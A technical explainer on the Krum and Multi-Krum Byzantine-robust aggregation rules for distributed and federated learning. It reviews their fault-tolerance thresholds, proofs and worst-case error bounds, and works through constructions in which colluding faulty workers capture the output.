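# Krum-style aggregation when more workers are faulty than it was designed for

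## How Krum selects an update and what its threshold means

Krum is a rule for combining the updates that many computers send to a central server while they train one machine-learning model together. The server picks the single update closest to its neighbours and discards the rest, rather than averaging them all as is usual, so a few wildly wrong updates have little influence. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the rule. The name plays on the term "Byzantine", which computer scientists use for a machine that may fail in any way, including by sending carefully designed false data. Krum was a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.

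Before running Krum, the operator must set how many faulty workers it should tolerate. The proofs behind Krum assume that the actual number is no larger.

### The training setting

The model consists of a long list of numbers, the parameter vector x, and training changes x step by step so that a cost function Q goes down. The direction in which Q rises fastest is its gradient, so each step moves x a little way against the gradient. In the distributed version, n workers share the labour of estimating the gradient. Every round has the same three parts:

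1. The server sends the current x to all n workers.
2. Each worker draws a sample of data, computes an estimate V of the gradient from it, and sends V back.
3. The server turns the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule F and updates the model: x(t+1) = x(t) − γ(t) · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γ(t) is the step size.

In federated learning, the workers are often phones or hospitals that keep their data private. Each worker usually takes several training steps on its own data and uploads the changed model, and the server aggregates the changes. Faulty workers pose the same problem in both settings.

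Honest workers follow this protocol, but a faulty worker may send any vector. Blanchard and colleagues list software bugs, network delays, skewed local data and attackers as causes of faults, and they plan for the worst of these. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier text of the same work, assumes that the faulty workers know the aggregation rule, see the honest vectors before choosing their own, and coordinate with one another. Sending nothing does not help them, since the server counts a missing vector as zero. The server is assumed to be reliable.

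Against such an opponent the plain average fails with a single faulty worker, and the proof takes one line. Suppose worker n wants the average to equal some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁).

The n vectors now sum to nU, so their average is U. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one faulty worker can do this to any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so weighting workers unequally doesn't prevent it. Giving the faulty worker a weight of zero would, but the server doesn't know which worker is faulty. An attacker who cannot see the honest vectors can't set the average to exactly U, but can still move it a long way by sending a large enough vector.

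### From distances to a selection

A natural repair is to choose the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This rule tolerates one faulty worker but not two. For example, suppose five honest workers send the one-dimensional gradients 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12, while one faulty worker sends 569 and its partner sends 100. The 569 moves the mean of all seven numbers to exactly 100, the partner's value. The mean of a set of points minimises the sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks 100.

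The far-away vector does its damage only because it counts in everyone's sum. One could search instead for the tightest cluster of n − f̂ vectors, where f̂ is the number of faulty workers to tolerate, but the number of clusters to check grows exponentially with n. Krum is a cheap compromise between the two ideas:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector Vᵢ, sort the other n − 1 vectors by distance and keep only the n − f̂ − 2 nearest.
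3. Add up the squared distances from Vᵢ to those nearest vectors. The sum is the Krum score of Vᵢ.
4. Output the vector with the lowest score. If several tie, take the one from the worker with the smallest identification number.

Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of workers but only linearly with the number of model parameters, which matters when a model has billions of them.

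Krum scores a vector using the n − f̂ − 2 nearest of the n − 1 other vectors. It leaves out the f̂ + 1 farthest, one more than the number of faults it is supposed to tolerate. If at most f̂ workers are faulty, at least one of the vectors left out of an honest vector's score therefore came from an honest worker. Any faulty vector that does enter that score is then no farther away than some honest one. Blanchard and colleagues use this to bound the score by distances between honest vectors alone. Their proof also requires n to be at least 2f̂ + 3.

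### A small example within the threshold

In this example, the five honest values stay the same and both faulty workers send 100. With f̂ = 2, n = 7 just meets the requirement on n, and each score is the sum of 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 squared distances.

| Vector | Sender | Three nearest others | Squared distances | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | honest | 4, 5, 7 | 1 + 4 + 16 | 21 |
| 4 | honest | 3, 5, 7 | 1 + 1 + 9 | 11 |
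| 5 | honest | 4, 3, 7 | 1 + 4 + 4 | 9 |
| 7 | honest | 5, 4, 3 | 4 + 9 + 16 | 29 |
| 12 | honest | 7, 5, 4 | 25 + 49 + 64 | 138 |
| 100 | faulty | 100, 12, 7 | 0 + 7,744 + 8,649 | 16,393 |
| 100 | faulty | 100, 12, 7 | 0 + 7,744 + 8,649 | 16,393 |

Krum outputs 5. The honest mean is 6.2, and the plain average of all seven values is 33. The distance between the two faulty vectors is zero, but each score needs three neighbours, so each faulty vector's score also includes its distances to two honest vectors, which make the score large. The earlier attack with 569 and 100 fails too. The honest scores don't change, and Krum selects 5 again.

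Krum can still select a faulty vector. If the two faulty workers both send 3.5, each gets a score of 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest of the seven, and the server applies a faulty update. When the threshold is met, a faulty vector must be close to honest ones to be selected. Blanchard and colleagues call the possible selection of a faulty vector the core difficulty of their proof, because that vector can have any distribution and may depend on what the honest workers sent.

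### Multi-Krum and the choice of m

Selecting one vector wastes the other workers' computation, so Multi-Krum averages m vectors instead. The 2017 text chooses them by running Krum m times, removing the selected vector after each run. It also mentions an alternative that requires less computation, computing the scores once and taking the m vectors with the lowest scores, but leaves open whether this is safe. This alternative has since become the standard meaning of Multi-Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, where Krum is the case m = 1.

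With a larger m, training needs fewer rounds, because averaging several noisy honest gradient estimates cancels some of the noise. In *AGGREGATHOR*, a 2019 system that added Krum-style aggregation to TensorFlow, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove a form of resilience for every m from 1 to n − f̂ − 2. Bareilles and colleagues allow m up to n − f̂, and that largest value gives the smallest upper bound on the worst-case error. They also report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum.

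In the example with two faulty values of 100, setting m = 3 averages 5, 4 and 3 to give 4, which happens to be slightly further from the honest mean of 6.2 than Krum's 5. With m = 5, the server averages the five honest vectors and gets 6.2. With m = 6, it has to include one of the faulty vectors, and the result rises to about 21.8. Choosing m therefore also requires an assumption about the number of faults, because a server that averages more vectors than there are honest workers must include a faulty one.

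### A later version that leaves out one vector fewer

Much of the newer theory concerns a slightly different rule under the same name. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) call it Krum* and score each vector on its n − f̂ − 1 nearest others, which leaves out f̂ vectors where the original leaves out f̂ + 1. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) acknowledge making the same change, which they describe as using the n − f̂ nearest vectors, counting the vector itself. Bareilles and colleagues describe their score as the same as the 2017 one, which is not quite right because theirs also counts one more neighbour.

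The difference can change which vector the server selects. For the seven vectors in the table, still with f̂ = 2, the later version adds up four squared distances. The vector 5 now scores 58 and the vector 7 scores 54, so the server selects 7.

The later version, Krum*, also raises the largest allowed f̂ by one. The original rule needs n to be at least 2f̂ + 3, so seven workers allow f̂ = 2 at most. Krum* needs only f̂ < n/2, so seven workers allow f̂ = 3. But with f̂ = 3, Krum* counts 7 − 3 − 1 = 3 neighbours, the same number as the original with f̂ = 2. In general, Krum* set to f̂ performs the same computation as the original set to f̂ − 1. The higher limit therefore comes from a better proof, and the error bound that Allouah and colleagues prove for three faulty workers out of seven also covers an original Krum server set to two. One fault more than the setting exceeds the original rule's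 stated threshold but does not remove every guarantee. Below, "Krum" means the original version unless the text says otherwise.

### The true number and the configured number

Most of this literature uses f for both the number of workers that are actually faulty and the number set in the aggregation rule, so its theorems read as if the server knew the true number. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) writes f for the true number and f̂ for the configured one, and notes that f̂ is an estimate because f is usually unknown in applications.

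In software, f̂ is an argument to a function. In Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, part of an open-source framework for federated learning, the caller supplies a number of malicious nodes and the number of nodes to select. The function described in Calicarpa's library reference *Krum / Multi-Krum* takes a "number of Byzantine gradients to tolerate" and sets m to n − f̂ − 2 if the user doesn't supply it. The scoring uses f̂ to decide how many neighbours count, but doesn't measure how many workers are actually faulty.

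If the estimate f̂ is larger than the true number of faults f, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. Chen and colleagues show that the best achievable bound on the error grows with f̂ even when f stays the same, which is a reason not to set f̂ to the largest permitted value by default. If f̂ is smaller than f, the number of faults exceeds the design threshold, and the effect depends on how and by how much it does so.

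### Three ways to exceed the limit

**More faults than configured, but an honest majority.** Here f is greater than f̂ and less than n/2. Suppose 6 of 20 workers are faulty, but the server is set to f̂ = 4. The setting is too low, but the problem is still solvable, because with 20 workers any setting from 6 to 8 would have kept Krum's guarantee. Whether the six faulty workers can exploit the error, and in particular achieve capture (moving the output arbitrarily far from the honest vectors), depends on n and f̂ as well as f.

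**A faulty majority** here means that f is at least n/2, which includes an exact tie. If 10 of the 20 workers send 0 and the other 10 send 1, either group could be the honest one, and no calculation on the 20 numbers can determine which. Changing f̂ doesn't help, and neither does replacing Krum with another rule that uses only the same vectors. Allouah and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can meet their robustness guarantee unless n > 2f. Chen and colleagues assume f < n/2 throughout because they consider the problem intractable otherwise, so their results on underestimating f apply only when most workers are honest.

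Large federated systems use client sampling, in which only a random subset of the workers takes part in each round. The threshold then applies to the vectors that arrive in that round, while the operator's knowledge of how many workers are faulty, if any, concerns the whole population. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are faulty, the server samples 10 per round, and it sets f̂ = 3. The average sample contains two faulty workers, which is within the limit. Some samples will contain four, which exceeds the limit even though most of the sampled workers are honest. A few will contain five or more, so honest workers will no longer be a majority. The next round draws a new sample and may contain no faulty workers, but it starts from the model produced by the round that exceeded the limit.

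## Proofs: what the stated tolerance bounds guarantee

If the operator sets f̂ to the true number of faulty workers, f, the 2017 proof covers every f with n > 2f + 2, and later proofs about Krum* cover every f with n > 2f. With n = 20 workers, the 2017 proof covers up to eight faulty workers and the later proofs cover up to nine.

The 2017 guarantee concerns the average direction of the update and holds only while the gradient is large compared with the noise in the workers' estimates. The later guarantee instead bounds the error of every output relative to how much the honest vectors differ from one another.

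### The 2017 guarantee

In the 2017 analysis, the honest workers' vectors are independent random estimates of the true gradient g, all drawn from the same distribution. The expected squared distance between an honest vector V and g is dσ², where d is the number of model parameters and σ² is the average variance per parameter. The typical error of one honest estimate is therefore √d·σ.

Blanchard and colleagues call an aggregation rule F (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α below 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions whatever the f faulty workers send:

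1. ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0. Here E F is the expected output, ‖g‖ is the length of g, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The condition means that the server moves downhill on average.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖ʳ stays below a combination of the corresponding quantities for honest estimates. This rules out outputs that are usually harmless but occasionally enormous.

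They prove that Krum meets both conditions if n > 2f + 2 and ‖g‖ > η(n, f) · √d · σ, where

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

The angle α is given by sin α = η(n, f) · √d · σ / ‖g‖, so the expected update can point further from the gradient when the gradient estimate is noisier or η is larger.

For 20 workers, three of them faulty, the fraction is (45 + 144)/12 = 15.75 and η is √(2 · 32.75), or about 8.1. The guarantee then requires the true gradient to be more than about 8.1 times as long as the typical error of one worker's estimate. With eight faulty workers, the fraction is (80 + 704)/2 = 392 and η rises to about 28.4. With nine, the denominator is zero and η is undefined.

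Honest workers can reduce σ by averaging over more data. An average over b examples has an error √b times smaller, so tolerating eight faulty workers instead of three at the same gradient length requires batches about 12 times as large. An operator who raises f̂ from 3 to 8 as a precaution stays within the limit on n but may well violate the condition on the gradient and lose the guarantee.

Adding honest workers doesn't necessarily reduce η. With f = 3 and n = 100, η is about 14.8, nearly twice its value at n = 20. The increase occurs because the proof adds an error term for each honest worker that Krum might select. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a smaller η would suffice.

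### Where the proof needs honest neighbours

The denominator n − 2f − 2 is a lower bound on the number of honest neighbours in each score, since each score uses n − f − 2 neighbours and at most f of them come from faulty workers.

Suppose Krum selects a faulty vector B. Its score is no higher than that of any honest vector, and the distances between honest vectors bound the honest scores. Those distances therefore also bound the sum of squared distances from B to its honest neighbours. Dividing this bound by the number of honest neighbours bounds the squared distance from B to their average. This last bound becomes tighter as the number of honest neighbours B must have increases.

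With 20 workers and f = 3, each score uses 15 neighbours, of which at least 12 are honest. With f = 8, each score uses ten neighbours, and the proof guarantees only two honest ones. With f = 9, each score uses nine neighbours and the proof allows for all nine to be faulty, so it cannot bound the distance from B to an honest vector.

Blanchard and colleagues also leave open whether the limit 2f + 2 < n is the best possible. Their count is slightly pessimistic because a faulty vector is not its own neighbour, so at most f − 1 of its neighbours are faulty and at least n − 2f − 1 are honest. With nine faulty workers out of 20, a selected faulty vector still has at least one honest neighbour, and a version of the argument with a different constant works.

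One step of the published proof doesn't hold as written. It assumes that the average of the selected vector's honest neighbours has expected value g. Each honest vector has that expected value, but Krum picks neighbours by distance, and a faulty worker can influence the pick. For example, let four honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that g = 0, and let one faulty worker always send +1. Krum outputs +1 whenever at least two honest workers send it, and the expected average of the output's honest neighbours is 0.375 rather than 0. The stated bound still holds for f ≥ 2, because the proof adds up f error terms, one for each faulty worker, while Krum selects only one vector per round, which leaves enough slack to repair the step.

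### What the guarantee means for training

Blanchard and colleagues derive a convergence theorem from (α, f)-resilience. If the gradient condition holds at every x, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the cost function is well behaved far from the origin, the gradient converges to zero with probability one.

Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise usually doesn't, so η · √d · σ eventually exceeds ‖g‖ and the gradient condition fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore read their theorem as a guarantee that training reaches a nearly flat region, where ‖g‖ is at most η · √d · σ. Inside that region, faulty workers can use the noise to bias the selection, as later attacks do. At n = 20, the gradient length below which the guarantee no longer holds is 3.5 times as large for f = 8 as for f = 3.

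Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) show how restrictive this condition is in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*. They study honest workers that add random noise to their gradients to protect private data. The noise keeps the variance above a fixed level everywhere, but close to a minimum the gradient becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of that level, so no aggregation rule can satisfy a condition of this form. They also note that the condition is sufficient for resilience but not necessary, so training that violates it may still succeed, though this proof no longer guarantees it.

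### Measuring the worst-case error

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues replace the statement about averages with one about every possible input. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖².

Here x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over S. If S is the honest set, the left side is the squared error and the right side is κ times the spread of the honest vectors. The server doesn't know which workers are honest, so the inequality must hold for every candidate set at once.

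Any number larger than a valid κ is also valid, so a rule has no single κ under this definition. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the largest possible ratio of squared error to spread, which is the smallest valid κ. They call a rule robust if κ* is finite.

In the earlier example, where two of the seven workers sent 100, Krum* selected 7. The honest values 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 have mean 6.2 and spread 10.16, so the ratio of squared error to spread is 0.64/10.16, or about 0.06. Over all possible inputs with n = 7 and f = 2, the worst ratio for Krum* is between 1.5 and 9.7.

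The coefficient κ also appears in a bound on training error. Suppose that honest workers send exact gradients and that the spread of those gradients never exceeds G². Allouah and colleagues prove that after T steps the server can output a model whose squared gradient norm is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so an error of up to 4κG² can remain however long training runs. If all honest workers have the same loss function, G is zero and so is the remaining error. Unlike the 2017 theorem, this one doesn't require the gradient to stay larger than the noise.

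For 20 workers, the known bounds on κ* are as follows.

| Bound | Formula for n = 20 | f = 3 | f = 8 | f = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.21 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Lower bound for Krum* (2026) | (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) | 1.13 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Upper bound for Krum* (2026) | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.08 | 17.5 | 32.1 |
| Upper bound for Krum* (2023) | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.29 | 18 | 33 |

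Bareilles and colleagues reverse the inequality in their main theorem, so the upper bound appears as a lower bound. Their proof and a later theorem in the paper have the correct sign.

The table applies to Krum*. The settings of the two versions differ by one, so the f = 9 column gives an upper bound for an original Krum server set to 8, whether eight or nine workers are faulty.

A simple input produces the Krum* lower bound. Nine workers send 1 and eleven send 0, and three of those sending 0 are faulty. Krum* outputs 0, because each 0 has more identical neighbours than each 1. The honest vectors are nine 1s and eight 0s, so the faulty workers changed the majority by sending the same value as eight honest workers. The honest mean is 9/17, which makes the squared error (9/17)². The spread is (9/17) · (8/17), and the ratio of error to spread is 9/8.

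Allouah and colleagues prove that Krum's κ* is at least 1/3 for every f ≥ 1, even when faulty workers are rare, because a single selected vector can represent the honest vectors badly when they are divided. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces every vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, before the server applies Krum or another rule. This lowers κ* to the order of f/n.

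### Why n > 2f is enough

The proof of the 2026 upper bound for Krum* has three steps. It divides each score by the number of vectors counted, so each score is an average squared distance.

1. The lowest score is at most twice the honest spread. If one averages the squared distance over all pairs of honest vectors, counting each vector's zero distance to itself, the result is exactly twice the spread. Each vector's n − f nearest vectors are at least as close as any other n − f, so the honest scores average no more than that, and the winning score is no higher than their average.
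2. The winner's n − f nearest vectors, including itself, and the n − f honest vectors come from the same n vectors. Two such groups must share at least (n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f members.
3. These shared vectors connect the winner to the honest mean. They are close to the winner because its score is low, and close to the honest mean because they belong to the honest group.

As few as n − 2f vectors may be shared, and in the worst case they account for all of the distance that the first step allowed for n − f vectors, which gives the factor (n − f)/(n − 2f). By the triangle inequality, the distance from the winner to the honest mean is at most (√2 + 1)√((n − f)/(n − 2f)) times the spread. The √2 comes from the distance between the winner and the shared vectors, and the 1 from the distance between the shared vectors and the honest mean. The 2023 proof combines these two distances with a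 looser inequality, so its bound on the squared distance has the constant 6 instead of (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83.

The argument works as long as the winner's neighbourhood and the honest group share at least one vector, which requires n > 2f. With 20 workers, nine of them faulty, they share at least two. With ten faulty workers they may share none, since the ten can be one another's nearest neighbours.

### Which proof covers Multi-Krum

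Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. At least two earlier papers contain proofs about Multi-Krum or a close variant, using different notions of robustness. The 2017 text also contains a proof sketch for the version that runs Krum repeatedly.

| Proof | Version of Multi-Krum | Requirement | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues, 2017 (sketch) | Krum run m times, removing each winner | 2f + 2 < n − m, n large | (α, f)-resilience |
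| Damaskinos and colleagues, 2019 | m lowest original scores | n ≥ 2f + 3, m ≤ n − f − 2 | (α, f)-resilience |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | m lowest Krum* scores | n > 2f, m ≤ n − f | (f, λ)-resilient averaging |
| Bareilles and colleagues, 2026 | m lowest Krum* scores | n > 2f, m ≤ n − f | Explicit bound on κ* |

The 2019 proof, for the AGGREGATHOR system, relies on the fact that a cone of less than 90 degrees is convex. If each of the m selected vectors points, on average, within such a cone around the gradient, then so does their average. Like the 2017 result for Krum, the proof assumes that the honest workers' estimates are independent and come from one distribution, and that the gradient is long compared with the noise.

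The theorem's formula for η has m in the denominator, but its derivation gives n − 2f − 2 instead. For n = 20, f = 8 and m = 10, the printed formula gives η as about 13.4, while the derivation gives 28.4. An operator using the printed formula would therefore think the method tolerates about twice as much noise as the derivation supports. With n = 20 and f = 9, the printed formula still gives a finite value, but the derivation breaks down because n − 2f − 2 is zero.

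A second problem is that the proof treats the score of the worst-scoring of the m selected vectors as no higher than any honest score, which is true only of the best-scoring vector. For the worst one, it follows only that some unselected honest vector scores at least as high. This may be enough to prove a bound of the same kind, but not necessarily with the same constant.

Farhadkhani and colleagues drop the assumptions about probability. Their property, (f, λ)-resilient averaging, requires the error to be at most λ times the greatest distance between any two honest vectors, for every input and every candidate honest set. The squared greatest distance is at most 2(n − f) times the spread, so any rule with this property also has κ* ≤ 2λ²(n − f). The 2022 proof therefore already showed that Multi-Krum is robust by the 2026 definition. Bareilles and colleagues add a much better bound, which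 doesn't grow with the number of workers when the share of faulty ones stays fixed.

For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, the upper bound on κ* at n = 20 and f = 3 is about 3.4, against 7.1 for Krum*. This advantage shrinks as f grows. At f = 8 the bounds are 17.3 and 17.5, and at f = 9 they are equal. Even at f = 3, the bounds don't prove that Multi-Krum has the smaller worst-case error, because its range for κ*, 0.86 to 3.4, overlaps with Krum*'s range of 1.13 to 7.1.

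### No rule can work with half the workers faulty

Every upper bound above grows without limit as f approaches n/2, and no aggregation rule can avoid this. The proof builds on the symmetry of an exact tie, where half the workers are faulty and either half could be the honest one.

Suppose half the workers send a vector a and the other half send a vector b at distance R from a. The correct output is a if the first half is honest and b if the second half is. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, so any rule produces the same output z. By the triangle inequality, the distances from z to a and b add up to at least R, so in one of the two cases the error is at least R/2, which can be arbitrarily large. The honest workers agree perfectly in both cases, so their spread is zero and no finite κ can satisfy the inequality.

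If more than half of the workers are faulty, one group of n − f workers can send a and a separate group of the same size can send b, while the remaining 2f − n workers send anything. Either group could be the honest one, so the same reasoning applies. Making the rule random doesn't help, because the expected distances from its output to a and b still add up to at least R.

Watching the workers over many rounds doesn't help either. Suppose that in every round, one group sends correct gradients of the cost ½‖x − a‖² and the other sends correct gradients of ½‖x − b‖². The server has no way to determine which cost it is supposed to minimise without other information, such as a small trusted dataset.

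With an honest majority, the argument fails because the two candidate honest groups share at least n − 2f workers, and a shared worker can't send both a and b. A weaker version still gives the lower bound for every rule. Suppose 17 of 20 workers send 0 and three send 1. If the 17 are the honest ones, their spread is zero and a robust rule must output 0. But three of those sending 0 could be the faulty ones, leaving an honest group of fourteen 0s and three 1s, with mean 3/17. The squared error of the output 0 is then 3/14 of the honest group's spread. In general, the ratio is f/(n − 2f).

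### A lower limit when honest workers disagree

An honest majority may still be too small if the honest workers' data differ enough. A fixed limit G² on the spread of their gradients is often unrealistic. For example, in a very small regression problem, one honest worker has the loss ½θ², with gradient θ, and another has a constant loss, with gradient 0. Their average gradient is θ/2, and the spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough.

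Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the permitted spread grow with the average honest gradient:

spread of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · ‖average honest gradient‖².

G covers the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and B covers disagreement that grows with the gradient. The small regression problem satisfies the inequality exactly with G = 0 and B = 1.

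They prove that, with G > 0, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for all problems that satisfy this inequality unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

With B = 0, the limit on the fraction of faulty workers is the familiar one half. With B = 1, it is one third, so at most six of 20 workers can be faulty.

The proof again compares two situations that look the same to the server, but now with three groups of workers. The first f workers have costs with a minimum at a distant point z. The last f have equally curved costs with a minimum at 0. The n − 2f in the middle have nearly flat costs, so their gradients are close to zero wherever the model is. The middle workers are honest in both situations, but they hardly influence where the honest minimum lies, so the server has to decide between two groups of equal size. If the last group is faulty, the correct answer is close to z, and if the first group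 is faulty, it is 0.

The value of B determines whether so many honest workers can send a zero gradient. Suppose the middle costs are completely flat, so that a fraction p = f/(n − f) of the honest workers sends some gradient v and the rest send 0. The average is then pv and the spread is p(1 − p)‖v‖². With G = 0, the inequality holds if B² ≥ (1 − p)/p = (n − 2f)/f, which is equivalent to f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

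Even when the number of faulty workers is below the limit, some error is unavoidable. In the worst case, the squared gradient norm at the final model is at least ¼ · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f). For n = 20 and B = 1, this lower bound is about 0.07G² with three faulty workers and 0.75G² with six.

A faulty fraction f/n below 1/(2 + B²) is not enough to guarantee that Krum converges. The matching convergence theorem in *Robust Distributed Learning* requires κB² < 1. A rule with the ideal coefficient κ = f/(n − 2f) would meet this condition whenever f/n is below 1/(2 + B²), but Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves that coefficient. For Krum* with n = 20 and f = 3, κ* is at least 1.13, so the theorem doesn't apply to Krum* when B = 1, even though 3/20 is well below the limit of one third. Nearest-neighbour mixing helps by reducing κ.

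An operator rarely knows B, but *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a worst-case bound for strongly convex problems, B² ≤ 2(L/μ − 1), where L is the greatest curvature of any honest worker's cost and μ is the smallest curvature of their average. If L/μ is 10, B² could be as large as 18 and the limit as low as 5 per cent. The actual B² may be far smaller. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) also states that 1/(2 + B²) is a worst-case limit. For a given G and B, some problem breaks down at this fraction, but others may tolerate more. Later work, such as *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026), still uses the formula as the tight limit for this model of heterogeneity.

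In an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning*, training failed well before half the workers were faulty. Ten honest workers trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and each held images of only one digit. Between one and nine faulty workers joined them and sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing and then either Krum or one of three other robust rules. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the workers were faulty, which here meant four out of 14. A limit of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but this is only a rough comparison, because the formula covers the worst problem and the worst attack, while the experiment tested only one problem and one attack.

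## Constructed counterexamples: how faulty workers take over the selection

As long as most workers are honest, faulty workers can't capture the original Krum if they exceed the configured number by one or two, but they can if they exceed it by three. With 20 workers and f̂ = 3, five faulty workers can only move the output to somewhere near the honest vectors, while six can move it as far as they like. The proofs above stop at some number of faults and leave open what happens beyond it, so showing that the rule fails there requires constructing vectors that make it fail.

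### A far vector and a partner at the average

The simplest construction works against the rule that ignores no distances and outputs the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. For any point p and received vectors x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄,

Σ‖p − xᵢ‖² = Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² + n‖p − x̄‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every p, so this rule outputs the received vector closest to the plain average. Faulty workers can therefore exploit it by moving the average. In the earlier example, one faulty worker sent 569 to move the average to 100, the value its partner sent. Blanchard and colleagues describe the general case, in which up to f − 1 faulty workers send vectors from an arbitrarily remote region and one more sends a vector close to the resulting average, or barycentre. A lone faulty worker can also move the average, but its own vector then lies much farther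 from the average than the honest ones do, so the rule won't select it.

Krum blocks this attack by leaving the f̂ + 1 largest distances out of every score, so an honest vector's score needn't include its distance to the far vector. But f̂ + 1 is fixed, and colluders (faulty workers that coordinate) can send more far vectors than that. Blanchard and colleagues don't pursue this, so the extension below is derived here from the definition of the score.

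Suppose a rule leaves the k largest distances out of each score. The colluders proceed as follows:

1. k + 1 of them send the same far vector, at distance D from the honest vectors. Every honest score must now include at least one of these distances.
2. One more colluder sends the average of all the honest vectors and a single far vector.

This construction takes k + 2 colluders. When k = 0, it is the 2017 construction, which uses two. The original Krum has k = f̂ + 1, so attacking it this way takes f̂ + 3 colluders.

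To see why the colluder at the average is selected, let all h honest vectors be 0. Every score includes at least one far vector, which adds D² to an honest vector's score. For a vector that has moved a small distance y towards the far ones, it adds only (D − y)², about 2Dy less, while the distances to the h honest vectors add hy². For small y, the reduction is larger than the increase. The score is lowest at y = D/(h + 1), which is the average in step 2. The colluder there scores D² · h/(h + 1), while each honest vector scores slightly more than D².

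### Six colluders against a threshold of three

With n = 20 and f̂ = 3, Krum adds up 15 squared distances per vector. In this example, 14 honest workers send 0, five faulty workers send 150, and a sixth sends 10, the average of fourteen 0s and one 150. The table gives the Krum scores of these 20 vectors for three settings of f̂.

| Value sent | Senders | Score, f̂ = 3 | Score, f̂ = 4 | Score, f̂ = 6 |
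|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 honest | 22,600 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 faulty | 21,000 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| 150 | 5 faulty | 244,600 | 222,100 | 177,100 |

At f̂ = 3, an honest worker's score is the sum of thirteen zeros, 10² and 150², which is 22,600. The vector at 10 scores fourteen times 10² plus 140², which is 21,000, so Krum outputs 10. If the faulty workers multiply their values by 1,000, every score grows by a factor of a million. The order stays the same, and Krum outputs 10,000. The same holds for any larger multiplier, so the error is unbounded even though the honest workers agree perfectly.

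With the correct setting, f̂ = 6, every honest vector scores 0, and one of them wins. For these 20 vectors, f̂ = 4 is already enough for an honest vector to win, because its score can then leave out all five far vectors.

The attack also works when the honest vectors differ from each other. If they differ by up to δ, the comparison between scores changes by an amount roughly proportional to δD, but the colluder's winning margin grows with D², so the colluder still wins once D is large enough. The colluders also don't need to know the honest vectors exactly. With the far vectors at 150, any value between 0 and about 21.4 beats the honest ones. In a model with many parameters, the colluders can also choose the direction, such as the one in which the loss rises fastest.

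The attack requires very large vectors. With 14 honest workers, the far vectors must be more than seven times as far from the honest ones as the vector Krum selects is. If the server rejected every vector longer than some limit L, the length of the selected vector in this construction would stay below about L/7.

More colluders have more influence over Krum's output. With nine faulty workers and f̂ still at 3, eight can send 150 and one can send 40, which is the average of eleven 0s and four 150s. Krum then outputs 40. Extra colluders never weaken the attack, because any who aren't needed can send what an honest worker would have sent.

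### Why five colluders are not enough

With one fewer far vector in the example, 15 honest workers send 0, four faulty workers send 150 and a fifth sends 10. Each honest vector's score now excludes all four far vectors and drops to 100. The vector at 10 scores 15 · 10² = 1,500, so Krum selects an honest vector.

No other placement of five faulty vectors does better. Let B be any faulty vector, r its distance to the nearest honest vector, and δ the greatest distance between two honest vectors.

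1. B has four faulty companions, so at least 11 of the 15 neighbours in its score are honest. Each is at least r away, so B scores at least 11r².
2. The honest vector nearest to B has 14 honest companions. Those 14 and B make 15 neighbours, so its score is at most 14δ² + r².
3. If Krum selects B, then 11r² ≤ 14δ² + r², which means that r is at most about 1.2δ.

Five faulty workers can therefore still get a bad vector selected, but it must be close to the honest vectors by this measure. If honest workers disagree a lot, 1.2δ may be far enough to do harm.

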